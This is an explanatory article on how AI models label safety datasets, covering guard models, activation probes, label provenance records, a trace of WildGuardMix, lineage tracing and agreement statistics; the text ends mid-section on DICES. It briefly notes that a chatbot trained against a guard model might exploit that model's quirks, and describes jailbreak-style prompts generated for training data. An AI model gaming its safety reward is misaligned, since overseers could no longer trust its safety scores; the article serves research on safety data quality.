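# Label provenance and inherited blind spots in AI-labeled safety data

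## What AI-labeled safety data is and what a model can inherit from it

AI-labeled safety data is a collection of texts, images or logs of software actions that an AI model has labeled as safe or unsafe. A typical item is a user's question to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer. Developers use the labels to train and test the safety systems around large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). They need more labels than they can easily pay people to write, so they use earlier models for much of the labeling. Wrong labels look the same as right ones in the finished file, and a system trained on the file learns both. It can also inherit the labeling model's standard for what counts as harm.

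The *labeler* is the person, group or model that assigned a label. The labeler follows a *policy*, the written rules on what counts as unsafe, which usually include a list of harm categories such as violence or self-harm.

### What the labels are for

Many labels are used to train guard models, which are classifiers that decide whether a prompt (what the user typed) or a response breaks a safety policy, so that the operator can block it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million samples, a mixture of human-labeled and machine-made data. When a sample had no label, several Qwen models each proposed one, and the team combined the proposals by a vote tuned on a small hand-labeled set.

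Harmlessness training needs a different kind of label, for which the labeler picks the less harmful of two responses to the same prompt. A *preference model* learns from many such choices to score any response. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train the chatbot to write responses that score well. A guard model can also supply the reward, and the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard this way to train a small chatbot model.

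AI labels are also used in evaluation, where a model that labels a chatbot's test answers is called a *judge*. Because the small chatbot might have learned to exploit quirks of Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team used two other models as judges. One rated 86.5 percent of the retrained chatbot's responses safe and the other 98.1 percent. Both judged the same chatbot, so the gap of almost twelve points comes from the choice of judge.

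In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 112 (77.8 percent) served only to test models. They also looked at 29 releases of leading models. Only 16 reported any safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data, whose labels outsiders can't check.

Developers also use safety labels to train probes, which are very small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.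 Cybersecurity experts picked and labeled the paper's core examples by hand. This seems unusual, since training data for probes is "almost always synthetic", according to Checkervarty (2026) in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, because labeled conversations are scarcest for the things one most wants to monitor.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, both to write the training conversations and to label the test conversations. Their probe was meant to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage, such as those about investment or medical advice. GPT-4o rated each test conversation's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped everything with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They checked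 subsets by hand and found the labels highly consistent with their own. Still, a filter of this kind removes the conversations GPT-4o was unsure about and keeps any that it mislabeled with high confidence.

### From an item to a stored label

A labeling step is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that a retired person asks a chatbot where to put $80,000 of savings, and the chatbot recommends borrowing against the house as well and putting everything into one small cryptocurrency. The developer sends a labeling model this exchange, the policy, and an instruction on the form of the reply. Say the policy lists violence, illegal acts, sexual content, personal data and self-harm. The labeling model finds no category that fits, and the developer's script stores this:

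`{"item": 4127, "target": "response", "label": "safe", "categories": []}`

The format is close to the one used for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models. Three language models each returned a record with a safe-or-unsafe verdict and, if unsafe, a list of harm categories. The final label took the majority verdict and pooled the categories.

The invented policy is also plausible. None of the nine categories in Qwen3Guard's policy is about financial advice, though a labeler could perhaps stretch "unethical acts" to cover the worst advice.

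A reader can't tell from this record whether the labeling model considered financial harm and found the advice acceptable, or never considered financial harm. A classifier trained on the file lacks this information too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the items under each label have in common.

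One miss can also lead to more wrong labels. The guard model paper *GLiGuard* (2026) took safe and unsafe labels from an older dataset and used GPT-4.1 to add one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe item. Safe items were automatically labeled "benign", and no model or person checked them again. Under that procedure, the cryptocurrency advice would carry two wrong labels, "safe" and "benign".

### How models took over from crowd workers

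Until about 2022, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which crowd workers chose between two model outputs, typically tens of thousands of times. That changed with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with 182,831 comparisons made by a language model.

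For each comparison, the labeling model received a conversation, one written principle, and two responses marked (A) and (B). One of the principles begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers took the model's probability of writing each letter next, scaled the two probabilities to sum to one, and stored them as the label. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 records the model's uncertainty, which a bare "A" would not, and these graded labels worked much better in training than all-or-nothing ones. All the labels depended on 16 principles that a small team had drafted for the experiment, with one picked at random for each comparison. The researchers wrote that they had chosen the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job.

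Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF, from the publisher Manning, treats Constitutional AI as the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data in this field. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, a set of slides that goes with the book, adds that synthetic data in this stage of training only worked once models of GPT-4's class had arrived. (Constitutional AI, which used older and weaker models, looks like an exception.)

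By 2026, using AI to label safety data was routine. For the guard model *DT-Guard* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 relabeled 1,918,565 samples pooled from existing sources, judging first the user's intent, then the harm category, then whether the sample was safe or unsafe. Samples whose new verdict matched the old label were accepted directly, and the rest went through repeated voting and expert checks. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to label individual steps in logs of AI agents at work. For each unsafe run, the model marked the step at which the danger first became visible, the step that broke the policy, and the last step at which someone could still have prevented the harm. Guard models have also become labelers. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, three existing guard models, including Qwen3Guard, labeled the requests and responses.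 Qwen3Guard's own training labels had come partly from Qwen models, so some of those models' judgments may have passed through it into *SafeAtlas-VL*.

People still take part in some labeling processes. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two human annotators label each item without AI help and without seeing each other's answers, and a language model labels it separately. If they disagree, another annotator and a second language model each propose a resolution, and three other people vote between the proposals without knowing which came from the model.

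It is harder to establish how common AI labeling is overall. Röttger and colleagues found that language models had written all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. That count covers who wrote the items, so the share with AI-written labels could be higher or lower. The reuse of older datasets may be more telling. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. When labels are copied along with the items, any labeling mistakes are copied into the new dataset too.

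### The case for AI labels

The first reason to use AI labels is cost. If a person spent half a minute on each sample in DT-Guard's pool, labeling the whole pool once would take about 16,000 hours, or eight working years. According to Lambert's book, AI feedback costs a fraction of what human preference labels do.

Models also label more consistently than crowds of workers, who may read the instructions differently or judge the same item differently when tired. As a rule of thumb, the book describes human labels as widely scattered but with little consistent slant, and preference labels from models as the reverse, "low-noise and high-bias". This seems right as a rough guide, and a model's consistency extends to its bad judgments as well as its good ones.

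An AI labeler also works from a written policy. People can read a policy and argue about it, which they cannot do with a hundred thousand separate labels. Bai and colleagues made this point about RLHF, where no one can summarize the labels' combined effect even when developers publish them. A written policy also makes relabeling easy. If the rules change, the developer edits the text and reruns the labeler, whereas a human project would have to hire and brief people again. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a labeling model, used relabeling to check a policy's wording. It labeled the same items under two wordings of one policy, and people reviewed only the items whose labels differed. This catches careless drafting with little human review, but an item that gets the same wrong label under both wordings never reaches a person.

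Safety datasets contain threats, abuse and instructions for self-harm, and labeling them with a model also reduces how much of this material people have to read.

Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

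### Random error, blind spot and value judgment

A *random error* is a wrong label that does not depend on the content of the item. For example, a labeler might mark one lentil soup recipe unsafe and label the next hundred recipes correctly.

A *blind spot* is a kind of content that a labeler consistently gets wrong. The cryptocurrency advice falls in a blind spot if the same labeler also passes reckless advice about pensions, loans and house purchases. People have blind spots too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some annotators who were supposed to rate only the chatbot's response marked it unsafe whenever the user had behaved badly, even if the chatbot had answered well.

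A *value judgment* is a label on which informed people differ because they weigh harms differently, so neither answer is plainly wrong. In the same study, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe.

Random errors, blind spots and value judgments are not always easy to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means making a moral choice, so what looks like poor drafting may hide a real disagreement. But the three problems need different remedies. A second, independent review of each item will catch many random errors. A blind spot may need a new rule, or a labeler that doesn't share it. For a value judgment, someone has to decide whose view the dataset should follow.

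Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for items whose safety depends on context or on the policy in force. To find them, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a looser model on one half of the data, applied both to the other half, and marked the items they labeled differently. This keeps some value judgments visible, but it would do little to reveal a blind spot that both models share. If both label reckless financial advice as safe, for example, it is not marked as controversial.

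### The example dataset

The calculations from here on use one invented dataset of 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. An AI labeler has marked every item safe or unsafe. The calculations assume that the correct label for each item is known, though in practice it never fully is.

| Subject | Items | Harmful | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
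| Everything else | 9,000 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 780 | 220 |

The labeler also wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless items. With the 220 misses, that makes 310 wrong labels, so 96.9 percent of the labels are correct. The labeler catches 95 percent of the harmful items outside financial advice but only 10 percent of those within it. The 180 harmful items it misses in financial advice are a blind spot. They account for more than half of all the wrong labels, though financial advice makes up only a tenth of the data.

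## Tracing where the labels came from

The stored record of the cryptocurrency advice contains a verdict but no reason for it. Finding the reason requires *label provenance*, a record of who or what assigned the label, under which policy and settings, and what changed afterwards.

### What a label record needs

A fuller record for the same item could look like this (all names are invented):

```
{"item": 4127, "target": "response", "label": "safe", "categories": [],
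 "item_source": "support-chat export 12, row 88",
 "policy": "harm-policy 3.2",
 "labeler": "examplemodel-2026-03-14",
 "prompt": "label-prompt 7", "temperature": 0.7,
 "votes": ["safe", "unsafe", "safe"], "voting_rule": "majority",
 "overrides": [], "human_review": "none",
 "date": "2026-05-02"}
```

Anyone who opens version 3.2 of this policy can see that it has no rule on financial advice. The votes are informative too. The script ran the labeler three times, and once it answered "unsafe", which the bare label hides. (The temperature setting controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, so one model can give different answers to the same question.)

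| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Source of the item | Two copies of one item pass for independent examples, and test items can slip into the training data |
| Policy version | Labels that follow different rules end up in the same column |
| Labeler and exact model version | A developer who discovers a fault in one model can't find the labels it assigned |
| Prompt and sampling settings | Nobody can rerun the labeling and expect comparable results |
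| Voting rule | A two-to-one verdict looks as certain as a unanimous one |
| Later overrides | Rerunning the labeler silently undoes people's corrections |
| Human review | Users assume that someone checked labels no one has read |
| Date | Labels from before and after a change in the labeler are impossible to separate |

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a paper on a guard model, the field has no common standard for harm categories, and each dataset and guard model defines its own. "Unsafe" may therefore mean different things in two datasets, and a developer who pools them needs both labeling policies to check whether it does.

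The date matters because a labeler can change during a job. Suppose that the labeler in the example dataset is a hosted service, and that its provider fixes the blind spot halfway through without telling anyone. The labeler catches 10 of the first 100 harmful items about financial advice and 95 of the second 100. Its recall, the share of truly harmful items that it marks as harmful, is 52.5 percent for financial advice as a whole, which is accurate for neither half. If the labels are dated, a developer could relabel the first half and keep the rest. Otherwise, the labeler looks mediocre throughout, and the only safe course is to relabel everything.

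Keeping such records takes little effort. The policy, model version, prompt and settings are usually the same for a whole batch, so each item needs only a batch number that points to them. Votes, overrides and human reviews differ from item to item and have to be stored with each label. Recording whether the reviewer saw the AI label first also helps, since a person who sees "safe" may go along with it.

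### What the standard formats can hold

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. Version 1.1 of the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends a web standard, PROV-O, for recording which people, programs and activities produced a piece of data. Dataset makers can attach this information to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example in the specification attributes a column of labels to software called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". Another links each label to the person who assigned it, and the same mechanism could link each label to a model.

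An older extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), adds fields for responsible AI, including one that lists the software used for annotation. Between them, the two specifications have room for nearly everything in a label record:

| Field | Where it could go in Croissant |
|---|---|
| Source of the item | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` |
| Labeler and model version | `prov:wasAttributedTo` or `rai:machineAnnotationTools` |
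| Date | `prov:endedAtTime` |
| Voting rule | `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis`, as free text |
| Policy, prompt, settings, human review | `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol`, as free text |
| Later overrides | `rai:dataManipulationProtocol`, as free text |

Software can't reliably compare policy versions across datasets when they are recorded as free text. The extension also has a field for the number of labels per item, but it counts only human labels, so three model votes on every item would be recorded as zero.

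Most of these fields are optional. One partial exception is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose 2026 rules for dataset papers require a yes-or-no answer on synthetic data, the addresses of any source datasets, and a description of how the authors collected and annotated the data. Papers with missing answers may be rejected. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced the change in May in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Under the guidance inside the official form, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, authors should also name the model, its version and the prompting strategy, and describe any human review of labels that a model proposed.

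An author who follows this guidance in full will have written most of a label record. But the conference's validator can only check that a file is complete and loads correctly, so a false entry would pass. The yes-or-no question about synthetic data can also miss labels made by a model. The guidance refers to synthetically generated "content", so an author could honestly answer no if people wrote the conversations and a model labeled them.

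Most people who download a safety dataset will first see its dataset card, the documentation page for a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face. The basic metadata in Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* covers the language, license, tags, name and type of task. An optional tag, `annotations_creators`, can be set to "machine-generated", but it doesn't identify which machine. Any further detail depends on what the uploader chooses to write.

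### A worked trace: WildGuardMix

Tracing labels usually means reading a paper closely, including its appendices. WildGuardMix is a good dataset to practice on because many later guard models have used it and its makers documented it better than most. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities built it and described it in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). It has about 92,000 examples with up to three labels each: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

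The training part has 86,759 items, which reached the dataset by five routes.

| Part of the training data | Items | Who wrote the prompts | Where the harm labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 35,642 | GPT-4 and a rewriting tool | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | GPT-4 and a rewriting tool | The instruction to the writing model, perhaps with a check by GPT-4 |
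| Hard cases for detecting refusals | 3,501 | Mostly GPT-4 | Mostly the instruction to the writing model |
| Real users' prompts | 1,888 | Users of public chatbots | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| "Annotator-written" prompts | 9,491 | People, for earlier datasets | GPT-4 |

To create the synthetic prompts, people first listed narrow topics within 13 kinds of harm. GPT-4 then wrote requests on each topic that a language model ought to refuse, so the label "harmful" was set before the text was written. It also wrote harmless requests that look alarming, such as a question about "building a bridge" with business clients. The WildTeaming tool turned some prompts of both kinds into jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a request so that a chatbot will comply), using two to seven tricks taken from real conversations. Eight language models wrote the responses. For each prompt, the researchers told the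 models to comply in one version and refuse in another.

Models don't always follow instructions, so GPT-4 then labeled the exchanges, and the researchers recategorized those that differed from what they had planned. As a check, they had people label 500 of these items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92 percent of items for harmful prompts, 82 percent for harmful responses and 95 percent for refusals.

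A label record for this part can be filled in almost completely. The model was gpt-4-0125-preview, and the appendix prints the prompt. The policy field is surprising because the prompt contains neither the 13 kinds of harm nor any other rules. GPT-4 first had to answer "Should the User's request be answered according to reasonable AI assistant policies?" The policy behind these labels was therefore whatever GPT-4 took to be reasonable in early 2024. Nobody can look that up, so later users have no written rule to check a disputed label against. Rao and colleagues tried versions with additional guidelines but kept this prompt because it performed best across their evaluations.

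GPT-4 assigned the harm labels for the "annotator-written" prompts in WildGuardMix, according to a short passage in the appendix. A reader could easily assume that these labels are human, because people wrote the prompts, some of them for datasets with human labels of their own. Apparently, none of the 86,759 training items has a harm label from a person. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) describes 85 percent of the training set as generated with GPT. That is about right for the text (the synthetic parts add up to 87 percent), but AI's share of the labeling is higher.

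The labels on real users' prompts are the least reliable. They came from the Moderation API, an OpenAI service that scores text for toxicity. Rao and colleagues tested the same service on their own test set and reported an F1 score of 12.1 for harmful prompts, against 87.9 for GPT-4. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. The low score is probably due to a difference in policy, since a politely worded request for help with fraud isn't toxic but is harmful by the standards of WildGuardMix. So one column of labels follows at least two policies, and some of the 944 user prompts marked benign may well be harmful. Probably few are, since most of what people ask chatbots is harmless. Real users' prompts make up 2 percent of the training set, but when the researchers left them out, their guard model's score on a separate test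 of real user prompts fell from 70.8 to 60.5.

The check on 500 items doesn't resolve any of this. Rao and colleagues considered filtering and auditing unnecessary for the last three parts in the table, which total 14,880 items. Quoting the 92 percent as the accuracy of WildGuardMix applies it to labels it was never meant to cover.

Three human annotators, hired through the research platform Prolific, independently judged each exchange in the test set, and the majority vote set the label. The paper reports 5,299 items, but that is the total number of labels across all three questions, for about 1,750 exchanges. The researchers also ran GPT-4 over the test set and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This is an efficient way to find human errors, but it left unchecked any item where the annotators and GPT-4 made the same mistake.

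### Where the labels went next

Other developers soon built on the dataset. *FlexGuard* (2026) trains a guard model on the training splits of WildGuardMix and Aegis2.0. *OmniGuard* (2025) uses WildGuardMix for both training and testing, and adds text-to-speech versions of 10,000 of its prompts. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes PolyGuard as a guard model trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, a mixture of real conversations and machine-translated WildGuardMix items. If the translated items kept their original labels, a single GPT-4 label now appears in many languages, and a mistake in it will look like agreement among many examples.

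Combining several datasets doesn't guarantee independence either. *OmniGuard* adds BeaverTails, another safety dataset, to WildGuardMix. Both datasets draw on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022, so part of their text comes from the same source.

Each time a dataset is copied, it can lose information about where its labels came from. In a dataset called THETIS on Hugging Face, some records give their source simply as WildGuardMix. Their IDs show that they passed through another dataset on the way, because they begin with the name of a file from Tülu, Ai2's project for training open chatbots. The file name also suggests that someone filtered the items and generated new responses. Renumbering the rows would erase this evidence. Another file on Hugging Face, which appears to be a copied subset of WildGuardMix, has columns for the prompt, the response and the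 two harm labels, but none for the labeler, the policy or the date. Someone who started from this file would have to recognize the data before they could find the right paper.

### Automated lineage tracing

A dataset's *lineage* is the chain of earlier datasets and models from which people made it. Tracing one dataset by hand takes hours, and its sources have sources of their own. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, had language models do the reading. The result is a graph, a network in which each point is a dataset and each arrow runs from a source to a dataset built from it. The program works through a queue and repeats four steps:

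1. It checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and establishes when it came out, taking the earlier of the upload date and the date of the accompanying paper.
2. An AI agent reads the dataset's documentation and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch these and strip out irrelevant material.
3. A further group of agents picks out the datasets that actually went into this one, leaving out those that the documentation mentions only as tests or for comparison. For each source they record the type of relation, their confidence and the supporting evidence.
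4. Another agent merges duplicates and matches informal names to Hugging Face's identifiers. It deletes impossible links, such as a source that came out after the dataset supposedly made from it. The remaining sources join the queue, and the cycle starts again.

For WildGuardMix, the third step should pick out HH-RLHF and the two collections of user conversations, and reject ToxicChat, which Rao and colleagues used only for testing. A person reviews any link the agents are unsure about.

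Starting from 83 popular datasets, the program found 430 datasets and 971 links. An earlier version of the method, in *OpenDataArena* (2025), had expanded 70 datasets to 411. In mathematics, the average depth of the chains was 5.18 steps in the earlier version and 2.92 in the later one. The two versions started from different datasets and seem to have drawn the boundaries of the field differently, so these statistics depend a lot on how one counts.

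The most striking result is contamination, where test questions end up in training data. Two mathematics datasets contained 79.48 percent and 57.97 percent of Omni-MATH, a test made of olympiad-level problems. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, never added Omni-MATH directly, but it was built on the first two and so contains 37.95 percent of the test's problems. A model trained on Caco-1.3M and then tested on Omni-MATH has therefore already been trained on those problems.

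Combining datasets can also introduce duplicates. Almost half of open-instruct-v1, a general-purpose dataset, was redundant because it included both a smaller dataset and a larger one that already contained the smaller one. In safety data, a wrong label duplicated this way would count twice in training.

Li and colleagues studied general, mathematics, code and science data for training chatbots, not safety labels, so the 37.95 percent can't serve as an estimate for safety labels. Unlike a test question, which stays in the data until someone removes it, a label is lost as soon as someone relabels the item, as DT-Guard's developers did with nearly two million samples. A lineage graph therefore shows where a bad label could have come from, but someone still has to check whether it is still in the data.

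The graph also omits labeling models, because its points are all datasets. This gap matters more for labels than for text. Rao and colleagues describe another family of safety classifiers, made for the test suite HarmBench and trained to imitate GPT-4 until they agreed closely with it. If those classifiers and WildGuardMix had no text in common, a graph of datasets would show them as unrelated, even though both took their standard for harm from GPT-4. A graph for safety labels would need points for models as well as datasets, and arrows that distinguish copied labels from new ones.

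Li and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Language models sometimes invent links, so people review the doubtful ones. The program can also find only what dataset makers have written down, so if they leave out a source, by accident or on purpose, the program will miss it.

### When the record is missing or false

Developers of safety classifiers often don't release their training data. According to Rao and colleagues, the developers of the HarmBench classifiers never disclosed theirs, and the training sets for MD-Judge and Meta's first Llama Guard aren't public either. Outsiders can test these models but can't inspect the labels used to train them.

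Labels from a hosted scoring service can also be hard to trace because the service changes over time. *RSafe* (2025) notes that OpenAI updates its moderation service continuously as its safety policies change. "Labeled with the Moderation API" therefore doesn't identify a labeler without a date, and Rao and colleagues give none for their 1,888 user prompts. Even with a date, an outsider can't rerun a version that the provider no longer offers. If the provider closes the service, only the stored labels remain. A model with downloadable weights can still be rerun, as long as someone keeps a copy.

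A record can also be wrong because the labeler lied. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on work that humans were supposed to do. Their tasks include rating and criticizing ChatGPT's answers, and some of the projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said they saw colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

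The evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. The work also wasn't specifically safety labeling. An earlier study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives some idea of the possible scale. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from the texts and the workers' keystrokes that between 33 and 46 percent had used a language model. Workers may be less tempted to use one for labeling, since clicking "safe" or "unsafe" takes much less effort than writing a summary.

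Cheating on labels would also be harder to catch. According to the internal documents that Cox obtained, reviewers are not supposed to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. A bare label has no wording or punctuation, so reviewers could check only speed, and a careful cheat could avoid suspicion by waiting before submitting. A dataset maker who needs human labels can reduce the risk by having people work under supervision or by asking for written reasons. A record that lists only "three human annotators" describes what the dataset maker paid for, which is not necessarily how the labels were produced.

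It is possible, to some extent, to identify an undisclosed teacher from the behavior of its student, the model trained on its outputs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained classifiers to pick the right teacher from a list of candidates based on the student's writing. Shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide, but grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of parts of speech, worked better.

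This approach has serious limits for safety labels. It can only choose among listed candidates, so it may identify the wrong model with high confidence if the real teacher isn't listed. It also needs text whose style can be analyzed. Some guard models explain their verdicts, but if a model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", investigators would have to look for mistakes it shares with the suspected teacher. Finding no trace wouldn't rule out a suspected teacher, because some traits can pass from teacher to student without leaving a visible mark in the data.

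### What disclosure law requires

Two laws make developers publish something about their training data, and neither would reliably reveal who labeled it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data. A provider that generated such data must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to do so, and give some information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. The summary could reveal which model did the labeling if the provider counts AI-made labels as synthetic data, but a provider might count only generated text or images. Even a complete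 summary would describe the model's training as a whole and wouldn't show which labels came from which model. A guard model that only sorts text into safe and unsafe probably isn't a general-purpose model, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to it.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe the types of labels. The developer must also say whether it used synthetic data generation, and may add what the synthetic data was for. But the law doesn't require the developer to say who or what assigned the labels. A developer could comply by writing that its data includes "safe" and "unsafe" labels and that it used synthetic data. That summary would be true of WildGuardMix, but it would leave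 out GPT-4, the Moderation API and the missing policy.

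## Measuring how well the labeling model agrees with people

Even a complete label record can't show whether the label is right. To check, a developer usually has people label a sample of the same items without seeing the AI labels, then compares the AI labels with the people's, which are called *reference labels*. Dataset papers often quote the agreement figure as proof of quality, but its meaning depends on how agreement was measured, who the people were and which items they labeled.

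### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that two labelers gave the same label. In the example dataset, the AI labeler matches the correct label on 9,690 of 10,000 items, so raw agreement is 96.9 percent.

| | AI label "unsafe" | AI label "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 870 | 9,130 | 10,000 |

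This measure flatters a labeler when most items are harmless. A script that marked everything safe without reading it would score 90 percent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

```
kappa = (raw agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is what the two labelers would reach if each kept their overall rate of "unsafe" labels but scattered them at random. The correct labels are 10 percent unsafe and the AI labels 8.7 percent, so the calculation is:

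1. Both say "unsafe" by chance: 0.100 × 0.087 = 0.0087.
2. Both say "safe" by chance: 0.900 × 0.913 = 0.8217.
3. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8304.
4. Kappa is (0.969 − 0.8304) / (1 − 0.8304), or about 0.82.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A script that marks everything safe would get 0. Many papers call anything above 0.6 "substantial" and anything above 0.8 "almost perfect". These terms come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who admitted that their cutoffs were arbitrary.

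Kappa also depends on how common harmful items are. The example labeler catches 78 percent of harmful items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, its kappa would be 0.77 if half the items in a dataset were harmful and 0.56 if 1 percent were. Two studies can therefore report quite different kappas for equally good labelers.

Cohen's kappa compares two labelers at a time, while *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number, even if some of them skipped items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5. With two labelers, two labels and a lot of data, alpha and kappa are usually close, and in the example dataset both are 0.82.

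### Why one overall figure can't reveal a blind spot

By the usual standards, 0.82 is an excellent kappa. The labeler behind it misses 90 percent of the harmful financial advice.

Raw agreement and kappa depend only on the four counts in the table above. Suppose a second labeler also missed 220 harmful items and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones, but its misses were spread evenly over all subjects. It would have the same raw agreement, kappa and alpha as the first labeler, even though it had no blind spot.

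Calculating the figures separately for each subject brings out the difference. (This assumes that the 90 false alarms are spread evenly, so that 8 of them fall in financial advice.)

| Subject | Raw agreement | Kappa | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 81.2% | 0.13 | 90% |
| Everything else | 98.6% | 0.92 | 5% |
| All items | 96.9% | 0.82 | 22% |

Raw agreement looks respectable even within financial advice, at 81.2 percent, because 800 of the 1,000 items are harmless and the labeler gets nearly all of those right. Validation reports should therefore include recall for each subject as well as an overall score.

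### Designing the comparison

The right number of raters depends on the kind of disagreement expected. If each rater mislabels one item in ten at random, the majority of three raters is wrong on 2.8 percent of items, and the majority of five on 0.9 percent. Three to five raters are therefore enough for random error.

Value judgments need many more raters. If 60 percent of the population would call a response unsafe, the majority of a three-person panel will call it safe 35 percent of the time. With 101 raters, this happens about 2 percent of the time. For such items, it makes more sense to store the share of raters who chose each label than the majority label.

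Adding more raters doesn't help if they all lack the relevant knowledge or background. A panel without financial knowledge might pass the cryptocurrency advice just as the AI labeler did, and the two would then agree perfectly. Raters should know the language and the subject, and where the labels involve value judgments, they should also resemble the people whose standards the dataset is meant to follow.

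The choice of items matters at least as much. A random sample of 500 from the example dataset would contain about ten harmful items of financial advice, nine of them mislabeled. Those nine disagreements would lower raw agreement by less than two percentage points, too little for a reader to notice in the overall figure. If the developer instead drew 200 items from financial advice and 300 from everything else, the sample would contain about 36 of these mistakes. The developer would then need to reweight the overall figure, counting the 81.2 percent agreement on financial advice for a tenth and the 98.6 percent on everything else for nine tenths, which gives 96.9 percent again.

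The people and the AI labeler should also get the same rules and the same material. If the people get the user's request and the AI labeler gets only the response, some of their disagreements will come from the missing request.

Finally, the model's agreement with people should be compared with how well the people agree with each other on the same items. A kappa of 0.65 is poor if the people reach 0.9 among themselves, but about as good as one can hope for if they reach 0.67. Both figures have to be measured the same way. Two people who each err at random on one item in ten agree with each other 82 percent of the time, but either would agree with the majority of three other such people 88 percent of the time. A paper that compares the model with the human majority, and then sets the result beside the agreement between individual people, therefore makes the model look better relative to people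 than it is.

### DICES and an early test of GPT-4

The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor, Díaz and colleagues published in 2023, uses about as many raters as anyone has. It includes 350 conversations on sensitive topics between crowd workers and LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the time. A separate group of 123 raters judged each conversation, answering questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarization. A conversation counts as unsafe for a rater who objected on any of these grounds.

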